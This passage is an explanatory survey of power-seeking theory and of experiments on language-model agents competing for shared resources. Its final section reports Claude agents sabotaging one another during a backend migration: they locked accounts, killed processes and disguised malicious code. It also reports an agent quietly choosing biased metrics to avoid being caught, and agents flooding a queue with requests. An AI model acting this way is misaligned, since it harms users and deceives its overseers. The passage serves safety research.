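The theorem compares how many reward functions favour each action. Take an agent that cares only about long-run average reward, and suppose the rewards for A, B and C are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. In four of the six possible orders, the highest reward is at B or C, so keeping the machine is optimal. Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Under certain conditions, if one action leaves more options open than another, then for any reward function, at least as many ways of shuffling its values among the states favour the first action as favour the second. This is what they mean by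 saying that optimal policies "tend" to seek power.

The main condition is a symmetry in which the larger set of options contains an exact copy of the smaller one, after swapping the labels of some pairs of states. In the diagram, swapping Released with Ready and A with B turns the upper branch into part of the lower one. The states in each branch must also be reachable only by choosing that branch at Start. If B and C both took one step longer to reach than A, the copy would no longer be exact for an agent that discounts the future. The paper describes these symmetries as hard to satisfy. A second theorem, for agents that care only about long-run average reward, ignores the route and compares only where the agent can end up.

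The second theorem applies to shutdown. If shutdown is a state the agent cannot leave, it offers only one lasting outcome, and under most reward functions the agent does better by ending up somewhere else. For the same reason, under most reward functions on the states of the video game Pac-Man, the agent does better by staying alive, even when the reward function is unlike the game's own scoring.

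The paper conjectures that agents will take resources from others, extrapolating from its theorems, but does not prove it. It says there is not yet a formal understanding of when power-seeking policies disempower other agents. Seeking POWER is also not always optimal. In one of the paper's examples, the move that leads to more POWER (3/4 against 2/3) is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions, because POWER measures an average and a few very good outcomes can raise it.

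Another of their results suggests when agents have little reason to hoard. If an agent can move from one state to another and back with certainty, in one step each way, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. A patient agent that can always get a machine back immediately therefore gains almost no POWER by keeping it. The agent has a stronger incentive to keep the machine when it might not get it back.

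### Trained agents and counted rewards

Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that they have not proved that superintelligent agents would seek power. They still expected their main conclusions to apply to learned policies, because researchers work to bring those policies closer to optimal. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a chapter that extends the theory to learned policies.

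The value of an option also depends on what the agent knows. In an example from the original paper, one branch leads to three outcomes, but the agent is very unlikely to discover the actions needed to reach two of them. A second branch leads to two outcomes it can easily find. An optimal agent has more POWER in the first branch, but the less knowledgeable agent has more in the second. Similarly, an agent gains little from fifty machines if it cannot divide its work among them.

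Whether a language-model agent seeks resources depends on the behaviour that training reinforced. If trainers rewarded success and did not penalise attempts, the arithmetic above suggests that training would favour making more attempts. If they also penalised waste, it might not. The theorem cannot show which would happen, because it counts reward functions without estimating how likely developers are to choose each one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

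Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, supports this objection with a thought experiment. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the environment, so the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If agents would go there, designers have an easy way to make them safe. If agents would instead treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what they will do, and the original result gives much weaker reason to expect them to avoid shutdown.

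The objection seems right about predictions that rest on counting alone. It is weaker when there are independent reasons to think that extra options have value. For example, a software agent with more computing time can run more tests, which helps with its task however anyone divides the possibilities into states.

### Useful things that are not worth pursuing

Thorstad also distinguishes the claim that something would help many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue it, as does Gallow in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. A powerful AI might find resources easier to get, but Gallow replies that a drawback is something the agent does not want, so nobody can assume the drawbacks would be small without assuming something about the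 agent's goals.

He then imagines a superintelligent agent with random desires and asks what it would be likely to choose. In a one-off choice between any two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either, so it is no more likely to acquire resources than to leave them alone. A bias appears when the agent makes a series of choices. Suppose it sees a different prize each day, and the game ends when it takes one. With five prizes, there is a 20% chance that the first is its favourite, and so an 80% chance that it will wait. An agent with random desires therefore tends to favour choices that leave it more choices later.

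Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias towards resources, or even towards survival. In one of his examples, a safe option ends the game, while a round of Russian roulette leads to another choice if the agent survives. The bias favours roulette because it can lead to that further choice. A defender of instrumental convergence can reply that one-off decisions are the wrong test, because resources matter mainly for what an agent can do later. This reply is fairly strong for shared computing, where a quota is a number of future calls. An agent that keeps its quota keeps later choices open, although delaying its task to build up more quota may leave it worse off.

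Even where a bias exists, it may be small. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which builds on instrumental convergence, concedes to Gallow that knowing a bias's direction but not its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction". Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a similar view formally. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks the claim may predict little, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by power without knowing its goals. The claim predicts more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. An agent with a share of a company's quota is nowhere near that position, so its operator learns more from its task and prices than from the general thesis.

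Thorstad and Gallow mainly criticise the argument that AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity. That argument depends on agents pursuing power to an extreme degree, and Thorstad thinks nobody has shown that they would. An agent could starve a support desk just by making 40 calls where 20 would do, so much of the criticism doesn't apply to the risk to shared services.

### Modest goals and learned restraint

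Whether an agent with a limited goal has reason to seek extra resources can depend on whether delay matters to it. Gallow observes that if an agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would just delay the milk. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that has to make 32 paperclips and loses nothing by taking longer. It could make them, use extra resources to check that there really are 32, and then check again. Each check makes it slightly more certain of success, so if checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do, it never stops.

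Another proposal is satisficing, which means accepting any result that is good enough. An agent that needs only a 95% chance of fixing the software fault can stop at 29 attempts. But 400 attempts also meet the target, and satisficing gives the agent no reason to prefer 29. The operator has to add that preference or impose a cap.

Agents may also hold back because they have learned to respect limits. Thorstad compares them to people, most of whom could use more money but would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about fairness, the law and other people. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

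This shows that a model can recognise an outrageous plan when someone describes it. Taking ten idle machines during a long task is less obviously wrong, and the agent may not know whose they are. Incidents like the one involving ROME, an agent that diverted computing power to cryptocurrency mining during training, are better evidence of what agents do when nobody asks them about the plan first. Even so, Thorstad's point weakens the fourth premise, because an agent that gives real weight to permissions can see that more machines would help and still not take them.

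### Taking early because others will

When other agents are present, even an agent that wants very little can have a reason to take resources early. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) mentions the first-mover advantage as a motive to explore a region for resources before others do. Bostrom was more cautious. An agent that starts late may find nothing left to acquire, and he thought the strategic considerations among powerful agents were not yet well understood.

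A small invented game shows how the incentive can arise. Six agents share five machines, and each needs exactly one machine in the afternoon for a job worth $10. An agent can take a machine in the morning and pay $1 to hold it idle, or wait until the afternoon, when a lottery assigns the remaining machines. If all six try to take one in the morning, the lottery happens then, and only the agents that get a machine pay.

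| Other agents that take early | Average gain from waiting | Average gain from taking early |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $8.33 | $9.00 |
| 2 | $7.50 | $9.00 |
| 4 | $5.00 | $9.00 |
| 5 | $0.00 | $7.50 |

An agent does better by taking early, whatever the others do. If all six follow this reasoning, each gains $7.50 on average, compared with $8.33 if they had all waited. Five machines also sit idle all morning when somebody else might have used them. Copies of one model are likely to reason alike, so all six may well take early. Experiments can test whether language models show more restraint than this when they share a resource.

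Raising the holding price to $2 for the morning makes waiting the better choice only while each agent expects most of the others to wait. If all the others wait, waiting is worth $8.33 to an agent and taking a machine is worth $8. Once two others have taken machines, waiting is worth only $7.50, so the agent does better to take one too.

Suspicion can have the same effect without any shortage. Suppose there are six machines for the six agents, and the holding price is $1 again. If everyone waits, each agent gets a machine and gains $10. If one agent takes two in the morning, the five that waited share four machines and gain an average of $8 each. Taking one early guarantees $9. An agent should therefore take one early if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that another agent will take two, even if it has no desire to hoard. It may be wrong about the others. If one machine were reserved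 for each agent, waiting would be worth $10 whatever the others did, and no agent would have a reason to take one early.

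## Experiments: language-model agents under scarcity

The games in the previous section assume that agents calculate their best move. Language models might show more restraint, or calculate badly. Researchers have tested groups of them with forks they can hold on to, capacity that renews every round, and stocks that disappear if the group takes too much.

### DPBench in full

Hasan and BusiReddyGari released DPBench, the benchmark with five agents and five forks, in February 2026 and later revised it. At every timestep an agent can take its left fork, take its right fork, release what it holds or wait. An agent that gets both forks eats, and the program then puts them back, so no agent can keep both. Agents see only their own state and the two forks beside them. If two agents reach for the same fork, the one with the lower seat number gets it. An episode lasts at most 30 timesteps and ends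 early if every agent holds exactly one fork.

The standard instructions tell the agents to avoid deadlock, maximise the group's meals and share them fairly. Selfish goals therefore can't explain the deadlocks.

| Player | Deadlocks when all act at once (95% interval) | Meals per timestep when all act at once | Deadlocks when taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% (11–47) | 0.45 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (34–74) | 0.46 | 60% |
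| Grok 4.1 | 70% (48–86) | 0.44 | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% (59–88) | 0.27 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% (74–97) | 0.15 | 0% |
| Random moves | 13% (5–30) | 0.30 | 0% |

The intervals are wide because each figure rests on only 20 or 30 episodes. Random players clearly deadlocked less often than four of the five models did. But GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok all ate about 50% more meals per timestep than the random players, so they used the forks well until they got stuck. This measure divides meals by the episode's length, and a deadlock ends the episode, so it leaves out the meals a group loses by deadlocking early. In a company's system, where a deadlock may last until somebody notices, that loss could easily outweigh the earlier efficiency.

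When agents take turns, each can see which forks are already taken, and three of the models never deadlocked. Claude's deadlock rate was 60%, mostly because it often chose to wait. It waited on about 36% of its moves, compared with 11% for Gemini, and DPBench counts episodes that stall until time runs out as deadlocks. Such a stall can happen without a ring of agents each holding a fork the next one needs, and a single agent could end it by acting. Hasan and BusiReddyGari think a prompt discouraging waiting would probably reduce the rate.

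### Messages, prompts and group size

The revised version also tries several remedies on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with five agents acting at once:

| Condition | Deadlocks | Meals per timestep |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 90% | 0.15 |
| Prompt without the goals | 100% | 0.00 |
| Memory of the last three timesteps | 85% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
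| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
| Advice to wait a turn or two at times | 0% | 0.28 |
| Advice to predict the neighbours' moves | 5% | 0.59 |
| Fixed order for taking forks | 0% | 0.73 |

A result of 0% in 20 episodes is compatible with a true rate as high as 16%. Even so, several of these remedies clearly work for this model.

The result for three rounds of messages overturns a main claim of the first version. That version tested only GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok, and concluded that communication does not solve the problem and can make it worse. Its main evidence was that one round of messages raised GPT-5.2's deadlocks from 5 episodes in 20 to 13 in 20. Claude's rate barely changed (55% to 60%) and Grok's fell (70% to 60%). Messages arrived a timestep late, after the sender had moved, and agents did what they had announced only 29% to 44% of the time. In the three-round condition, agents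 exchange plans three times before anyone acts, so if the first exchange shows that everyone plans to reach left, someone can change plans. The one-round results support the narrower claim that a single late message doesn't help, and the three-round result covers only one model.

The first version also reported deadlock rates of 95% and above, from tables with three agents. The revision drops those tables because random players deadlocked there too, about 60% of the time.

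One of its transcripts shows how identical reasoning failed. Three GPT-5.2 agents each decided that a consistent order would help, and all three took their right fork. Each had applied resource ordering relative to its own seat. An order over the forks themselves would have had one of them take its left fork first.

The successful prompt includes such a rule, under which agents in even-numbered seats take the right fork first and those in odd-numbered seats take the left fork first. Every episode with this prompt produced 22 meals, which suggests that the agents followed the rule mechanically. But they shared the meals less equally than in any other condition in the revised results, with a fairness score of 0.41, where 1 means equal shares.

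Advice to predict the neighbours' actions also worked in DPBench, whereas a warning about other drivers made traffic far worse in the road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues. The results probably differ because of what happens when every agent responds the same way. The DPBench prompt suggests waiting if everyone seems about to grab a resource, and five agents that all wait lose only a turn, whereas fifty drivers who all avoid the recommended road crowd the other one.

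Groups of ten deadlocked much less often, at 10% for Gemini and 17% for Llama. Larger groups can deadlock less without coordinating better, because a single agent that acts differently is enough to prevent a complete ring, and DPBench does not count smaller blockages. If each agent independently reaches left with a probability of 90%, all agents in a group of five do so 59% of the time, but all agents in a group of ten do so only 35% of the time. Still, Gemini's groups of ten used the forks well, eating 1.11 meals per timestep against 0.59 for random players.

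### Later models at the same table

*Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, June 2026) comes closest to repeating the earlier work. It tested newer models over 30 episodes each. With five agents, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of episodes, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%. The agents took turns in an order that the program shuffled each round, and each had only five turns. Together, the five agents ate an average of 1.4 to 2.6 meals per episode.

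GPT-5.2 never deadlocked when taking turns in DPBench. GPT-5.4 did worse in the other test, but the two tests differ in prompts, actions and length, and any of these could explain the gap. No one appears to have published a repeat of DPBench's simultaneous test with models from the second half of 2026, so it is unknown whether the newest models would still deadlock.

The June study also shows that a group can score well while achieving nothing. Its reward gives 1 point for ending without deadlock, adds half the meal rate, and subtracts penalties for unequal meals and idle moves. Mistral-Small 24B avoided deadlock in 83% of episodes, idled on 6% of its moves and never ate. Its average reward was therefore 0.833 − 0.1 × 0.062 = 0.827, close to the 0.866 of Claude Opus 4.7, which did eat. An operator who monitors only for deadlock would also miss this failure.

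Language models can solve the dining philosophers problem when one model plans for every philosopher. In *TraceFix* (2026), a model asked to write a protocol for seven philosophers in advance produced a correct ordering of the forks on its first attempt. The difficulty seems to come from agents acting separately at the same time, which is a reason to agree on a protocol beforehand and have ordinary software enforce it.

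### A limit on what identical agents can do

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, work out how far chance can separate identical agents. Two agents face eight targets, and an agent takes a target only if the other does not pick it in the same step. Suppose both choose independently with the same probabilities *p*₁ to *p*₈. The chance that they collide is

*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*₈²,

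which is smallest when all eight probabilities are equal, and then comes to 1/8. The agents therefore pick different targets at most 7/8 of the time. To finish in the minimum of four steps, they must avoid each other with eight targets left, then six, four and two. The chance of that is at most

7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 27%.

Changing the model, the shared prompt or the temperature (which sets how random the output is) cannot raise this limit while both agents draw from the same probabilities.

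Giving the agents different names is not enough to set them apart. With randomness switched off, a pair named Leader and Follower completed no episodes, because the names did not indicate which targets each agent should take. In the main tests, which used the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and allowed ten steps, pairs that reasoned normally took all eight targets in 41% of episodes, and pairs that predicted each other did so in 73%. In separate checks, these predictions were right only about 30% of the time when the agents had to divide the targets, but over 90% of the time when both had to choose the same one. In the paper's own method, agents are instructed to work out from the scene how the team should divide the work, then take the part that their role indicates. Pairs using this method succeeded in 99% of episodes.

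### The El Farol game and its random baseline

Agents that share a pool of calls don't hold on to any resource, and problems arise when too many ask at once. Economists and physicists study this with the El Farol game, named after a bar in Santa Fe that people enjoy only when it isn't crowded. In each round, *N* agents decide separately whether to ask for one unit of a resource with capacity *C*. The resource is overloaded if more than *C* agents ask.

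A natural baseline is a group in which each agent independently asks with probability *C*/*N*, so that average demand equals capacity. With three agents and one unit, each asks a third of the time. The chance that nobody asks is (2/3)³ = 8/27, and the chance that exactly one asks is 3 × 1/3 × (2/3)² = 12/27. That leaves a 7/27 chance, or 25.9%, that two or more ask and overload the resource. With four agents and two units, each asks half the time, and the chance of an overload, when three or four ask, is 4/16 + 1/16 = 31.25%. Agents that asked less often would cause fewer overloads but waste more capacity.

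In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson compared language models with this baseline in 43 runs, each with three or four agents and 30 to 100 rounds. The agents received *N*, *C* and the attendance in recent rounds, but could not exchange messages. With four agents and two units, smaller models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded the system in 53.8% of rounds. Larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded it in 72.5%.

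Both figures are far above 31.25%, but the agents' instructions were to win as many rounds as possible, not to protect the system. An agent won a round if it asked and there was room for everyone who asked, or if it stayed away and the others overloaded the system. Suppose the other three agents each ask half the time. An agent that asks wins if at most one of them asks, a chance of 1/2, while an agent that stays away wins only if all three ask, a chance of 1/8. An agent trying to win should therefore ask more often than the baseline does.

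The two choices become equally good when every agent asks with probability *p*, where

*p*³ − 3*p*² + 1 = 0.

This gives *p* ≈ 0.65 and an overload in 57% of rounds. For three agents and one unit, the same reasoning gives an overload in 50% of rounds. The smaller models' 53.8% is therefore roughly what independent players would produce if each pursued its own score, but the larger models' 72.5% needs a further explanation.

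There are good reasons to doubt that this figure measures the effect of model size. Mori and Johnson point out that their runs vary group size, capacity, personality prompts and the source of randomness along with the model, and they give no confidence intervals for the comparison. The figure is also hard to reconcile with another of their results. They sort the agents into three types by behaviour, and in one set of four-agent runs with large models, 19 of the 20 agents belong to a type that contributed to overload in only 21% of rounds on average. If the 72.5% comes from those runs, the average agent must have contributed to overload in at least 54% of rounds, because each overload takes at least three of the four agents. That rate is too high to be consistent with the type's 21% average.

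Prompts strongly affected how often agents overloaded the system. In runs with three larger models and one unit, agents with a cautious personality did so in 25% of rounds, compared with 70% for groups told to be contrarian, 81% for groups told that patterns repeat, and 89% for optimists. An operator who tells every agent to be persistent and optimistic may unintentionally increase the load on a shared service.

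Agents that rarely asked for a unit went longest without one. About a quarter of all 154 agents asked in only 20% of rounds, and their longest gap without a unit averaged 73.5 rounds. Nearly half asked in about 85% of rounds, and their longest gap still averaged 35 rounds because nobody obtains a unit in an overload. Agents that asked a little more than half the time had the shortest gaps, about 11 rounds. These averages are approximate because they mix runs of different lengths. A cautious agent starves partly by its own choice, like a person who stops trying because a service always seems busy.

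### High demand and synchronised demand

An overload can occur because agents ask too often or because they ask at the same time. Suppose each of *N* agents asks with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two agents' choices is ρ, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 that they always match. The variance of total demand, which measures how widely it swings around its average, is

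*Np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ].

When 20 agents each request a resource half the time, average demand is 10. If the resource has room for 13 and the agents choose independently, the variance of demand is 5 and overloads occur in 6% of rounds. If the correlation between any two agents' choices is 0.2, the variance is 5 × (1 + 19 × 0.2) = 24, and overloads occur in 27% of rounds under the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated choices. Each agent still requests the resource half the time, so an operator who measured the agents one at a time would not see the difference.

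Mori and Johnson suggest that language models overload the system because their similar reasoning produces this kind of correlation. Their measurements give this idea little support. Their diversity score is 3 when three agents' choices are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly, and the groups of agents with identical personalities scored between 2.88 and 2.98. The optimists' 89% has a simpler explanation, since three agents choosing independently, each asking 80% of the time, would overload a single unit in 90% of rounds.

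In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), 20 agents could talk to one another and formed social groups. Attendance settled slightly above the limit, according to Mori and Johnson's summary. The road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues is better evidence of synchronised choices, because its agents switched roads together.

An operator who wants to prevent overload needs to know whether demand is too high on average or the agents are just asking at the same time. A cap or a price reduces average demand. If the average is acceptable, random delays spread the requests out. Mori and Johnson recommend having a model set the general policy and using a random draw to make each decision. In some of their runs, the program reversed 15% of the agents' decisions at random, so their data include moves the agents did not choose.

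### What Johnson's small models did

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents play a similar game with capacities from 1 to 6. Johnson chose models with only 124 to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) because models that small could run on a car or a medical device.

The models had a narrow job. Each read a list of recent attendance figures, such as 3, 1, 2, 4, and gave a probability for every possible next figure. Outside code, which knew the capacity, added up the probabilities of the figures that would fit within it. The sum, *f*, is the forecast chance of room. The code combined it with the agent's disposition *d*, a number between 0 and 1, to get

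chance of asking = *d* × *f* + (1 − *d*) × (1 − *f*),

and then tossed a weighted coin. An agent with *d* = 1 follows its model's forecast, and one with *d* = 0 does the opposite. The models never saw the capacity or chose an action.

Johnson compared five populations:

1. Agents that ask at random with probability *C*/*N*.
2. Identical models whose dispositions change in response to wins and losses.
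3. Different models that always follow their forecasts.
4. Different models with changing dispositions.
5. The same as the fourth, plus code that groups agents with similar dispositions into "tribes".

When capacity was below about half the number of agents, the random agents had the fewest overloads. Above that point, the fourth and fifth populations had almost no overloads. Johnson concludes that sophistication harms a population when resources are scarce and helps it when they are plentiful.

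The design cannot test a claim as broad as the word "intelligence" in the title implies. The population that did best under scarcity used no model forecasts, and its agents already requested the resource at a rate that matched capacity. This suggests that when there is little to share, agents do better by requesting at random, at a rate calibrated to capacity, than by relying on uncalibrated forecasts.

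The formula also explains much of the change near one half. The dispositions start evenly spread between 0 and 1, so they average 0.5. If every agent had the same forecast *f*, the average chance of asking would be 0.5 × *f* + 0.5 × (1 − *f*) = 0.5 for any *f*. Seven agents would then average 3.5 requests a round, so requests would usually exceed a capacity of 1 or 2 and rarely exceed a capacity of 5 or 6. The dispositions change during play, but Johnson reports that demand in the population with tribes stayed around 3 to 4 instead of rising with capacity.

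Splitting agents into tribes can limit the effect of correlated choices. Seven agents that all move together can produce a variance of up to 7² = 49, while two opposed groups of three and one loner can produce at most 3² + 3² + 1² = 19. In a version with 15 agents, tribes cut the overload rate by about 12 percentage points when capacity was 40% of the population, but raised it by about 9 points when capacity was 67%. Breaking up a crowd can therefore help even if the agents within each group still act alike. Johnson acknowledges that the experiment does not show that agents would form tribes on their own, since the code formed them.

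Johnson also reports that some agents benefit while the system fails. With a capacity of 1 and tribes switched on, agents that followed their forecasts won 84% of rounds, although 92% of rounds had overloads. Staying away from an overload counts as a win, so at least about nine-tenths of those wins came in rounds when the agent received nothing. Avoiding a pointless attempt has some value for a device on battery power but none for a support desk that needs the calls.

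There appears to be no published repetition of either El Farol study with models released in 2026.

### Shared stocks

Experiments with resources that heavy use can deplete, such as fisheries, test whether agents will take less now to preserve the supply for later. Request quotas differ from these resources because they refill however heavily agents use them. The nearest equivalent to a fishery in shared computing is a service that loses capacity under overload.

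Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left after each month's catch double, up to 100 tonnes. Five agents can each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely, because the remaining 50 grow back to 100. If they each take 12, a fifth more, 40 remain and grow to 80. After the next catch, 20 remain and grow to 40, and in the third month the agents catch all that is left.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced the main experiment of this kind, GovSim, in which agents share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. In each of up to 12 rounds, five copies of one model choose their harvests at the same time and then discuss them. This communication was essential to success, but in 2024 only the most powerful models ever sustained the resource, and the best had a survival rate below 54%.

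*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most failures to agents' inability to work out the long-term effects of harvesting. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a hint that spares agents this calculation by stating that the resource will shrink next month if everyone takes more than a specified amount.

Yuan and colleagues ran GovSim in 2026 with no discussion at all, again using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They changed only the instructions on how to reason:

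| How the agents reason | Survival | Total harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Normally | 26.5% | 155 |
| By predicting the others | 32.2% | 207 |
| By rejecting arbitrary conventions | 59.2% | 342 |
| By dividing the resource according to the scene | 85.2% | 400 |

Survival here appears to mean the average share of the 12 rounds that the stock lasted, so these figures are not comparable with the 54% from 2024. The last row shows results for the researchers' own method, which they tested on one medium-sized model.

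Groups that held back also harvested more than twice as much in total as those that reasoned normally. Predicting what the others would do helped little, and one form of prediction made outcomes worse. In the pollution scenario, agents that inferred the others' intentions took everything at once and lasted only one of twelve rounds (8.3%) in all 50 games. Yuan and colleagues explain that an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. The same reasoning led all six agents to take machines early in the invented game in the previous section.

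The successful method also depended on having agents consider whether anyone already owns a share. When the researchers removed this step, survival fell from 85% to 58%. The agents still took equal shares, but they divided the whole stock instead of the part that could grow back. In the lake example, each agent would take 20 tonnes instead of 10.

Agents may do better if they can enforce rules on one another. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents managing a fishery could penalise excessive catches, move resources between members or expel someone. When fish were abundant, these powers raised the chance that all five survived by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when the fishery could not feed all five, as might be expected, because rules can prevent waste but cannot enlarge the resource. Longer reasoning and a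 reserve built up beforehand each helped somewhat.

GovSim's instructions focus on the shared resource, but an agent's prompt in a company is more likely to describe only its own job. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) studies the latter situation with four copies of one model that share a renewable energy reserve. Each has a private goal of keeping its own electricity supply running and is not asked to preserve the reserve. The paper treats the resulting over-use as a coordination failure that defeats the agents' own aims, because an empty reserve interrupts every supply.

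*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* points out that all the agents in GovSim have the same role and the same right to harvest. Its own game gives one agent the right to take everything left in the pool. Claims on real services are often unequal too, for example when a support desk should come before background reports. Agents could keep a stock healthy and share it equally and still give the desk too little.

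Many of these results come from models that are no longer the strongest. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, a GovSim study from August 2026, used GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Stronger models may be better at working out how much they can take from a stock without depleting it. Greater capability would not remove the problem of identical choices, because the limit of 7/8 in the eight-target game holds for any two agents that choose with the same probabilities.

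## Experiments and incidents in which agents took resources from others

In most of the experiments described so far, an agent could ask for a fork or a share of the fish but could not take what another agent already held. An agent that runs shell commands on a machine where it has administrator rights can end another agent's process (a running program), lock its account or overwrite its work. The evidence that agents do this comes from a few controlled tests and from incidents that developers reported about their own models.

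The argument that extra resources help with almost any goal offers one explanation for such acts. Other explanations are possible, and they lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | What an observer would expect to see |
|---|---|
| More resources would help with the agent's goal | The agent takes more than it needs at the moment and puts it to use for the goal |
| Something blocks the task | The agent acts only against the obstacle and stops once the way is clear |
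| The agent imitates its training data | It follows a familiar script, whether or not the result helps |
| The agent is exploring during training | Odd actions turn up now and then, and fade unless training rewards them |

These can overlap. An agent that ends a rival's process to clear its way may have learned the method from a system administrator's manual.

### Three migrations of one backend

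Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which three copies of one Claude model worked on the same Python backend, the part of a software product that runs on a server. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the backend ran on a fourth. Each agent started with instructions to migrate the backend to a different language (Rust, Go and TypeScript appear in the published excerpts) and without any information that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes for each model, from Sonnet 4.6 to Mythos 5, and observed each group for four hours.

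The agents were competing for control of a single program, so more computing power would not have resolved the conflict. All the models soon took the other agents' changes for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage those agents. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival processes, and deployed malicious code disguised as another agent's. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript, so that the TypeScript agent's watchdog (a program that checks what is running and restores that agent's version) would leave it running.

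A conflict like this can harm the backend's users more than the agents. Suppose each agent's watchdog checks the server once a minute and reinstalls its own version if it finds another, and each reinstallation interrupts the service for 10 seconds. Three watchdogs that check at different moments would keep the service down for half of every minute. Each agent's log would still show a successful deployment every minute, so a monitor that counts deployments would miss this livelock.

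Anthropic classed an episode as ending by truce if all the agents agreed to a resolution, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by force if one agent locked the others out, for example by removing their administrator rights. The remaining episodes had not settled when time ran out. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of episodes, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

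The 98% figure covers how episodes ended, not whether they were peaceful throughout. In some, a Mythos 5 agent won by force before reversing what it had done and making a truce. An episode would still count as a success if a company's backend failed for an hour before the agents apologised to one another. Anthropic describes the fighting as consistent across models but does not give a sabotage rate for each model.

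A truce between agents also may not give users what they asked for. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest in which the programming language with the best performance would win. In one of these, the Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, while taking care not to be caught "metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost and abandoned their users' instructions. No one asked those users whether they had chosen their language for its performance.

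In many of the episodes that ended in a truce, agents left apologies in commit messages or text files, explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene. Anthropic does not count these requests or describe any other messages to the users. Three people who had given contradictory instructions could have resolved the conflict in a short conversation, so how soon an agent asks for help matters at least as much as whether the agents eventually reach a truce. Agents do not always ask for help. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that there is currently no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop a swarm of OpenAI agents that carried out an attack in the summer of 2026.

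The obstacle explanation fits the migration test best. The agents acted against whatever was undoing their work, and many stopped once they realised that the others had conflicting instructions. Anthropic describes no agent taking machines or quota that the migration did not need. The disguises may well come from training data, since malware often hides under harmless names. But one Opus 4.8 agent chose such a name because a rival might search for its script by name, which suggests that it was adapting the trick to its situation as well as copying it. Whatever the cause, locking a colleague's account still counts as resource-seeking if the task did not authorise it.

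The published results include no comparison with agents that knew about one another from the start or with agents that had no power over one another's accounts, either of which could have narrowed the cause further. The results show that different models behave very differently in one situation, and the test had enough episodes to rule out luck as the explanation for a gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.6.

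It is less clear why Mythos 5 did so well. A LessWrong forum post that borrows Anthropic's title, *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, asks whether the cooperation emerged by itself or was deliberately trained. If Anthropic trained the model on similar conflicts, the 98% figure is a poorer guide to how it would handle unfamiliar ones. Anthropic doubts that capability is enough to produce cooperation, because Mythos-class models often locked the others out before resolving the conflict, and a more capable model can use force more quickly.

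### Thirty requests a second

Agents can also deprive others of resources without taking anything the others already hold. In another test, Anthropic had agents manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. When the agents had no other means of coordinating, they set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

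The incentive behind this is similar to the incentive to take a machine early. Suppose 20 agents and a person compete for places in a queue that picks at random among the requests it receives. The person sends one request every ten seconds.

| How often the agents ask | Places won by one fast agent or, if all are equal, by each agent | Places won by the person |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 ask once a second | 5% | 0.5% |
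| One asks 30 times a second, the others once | 61% | 0.2% |
| All 20 ask 30 times a second | 5% | 0.017% |

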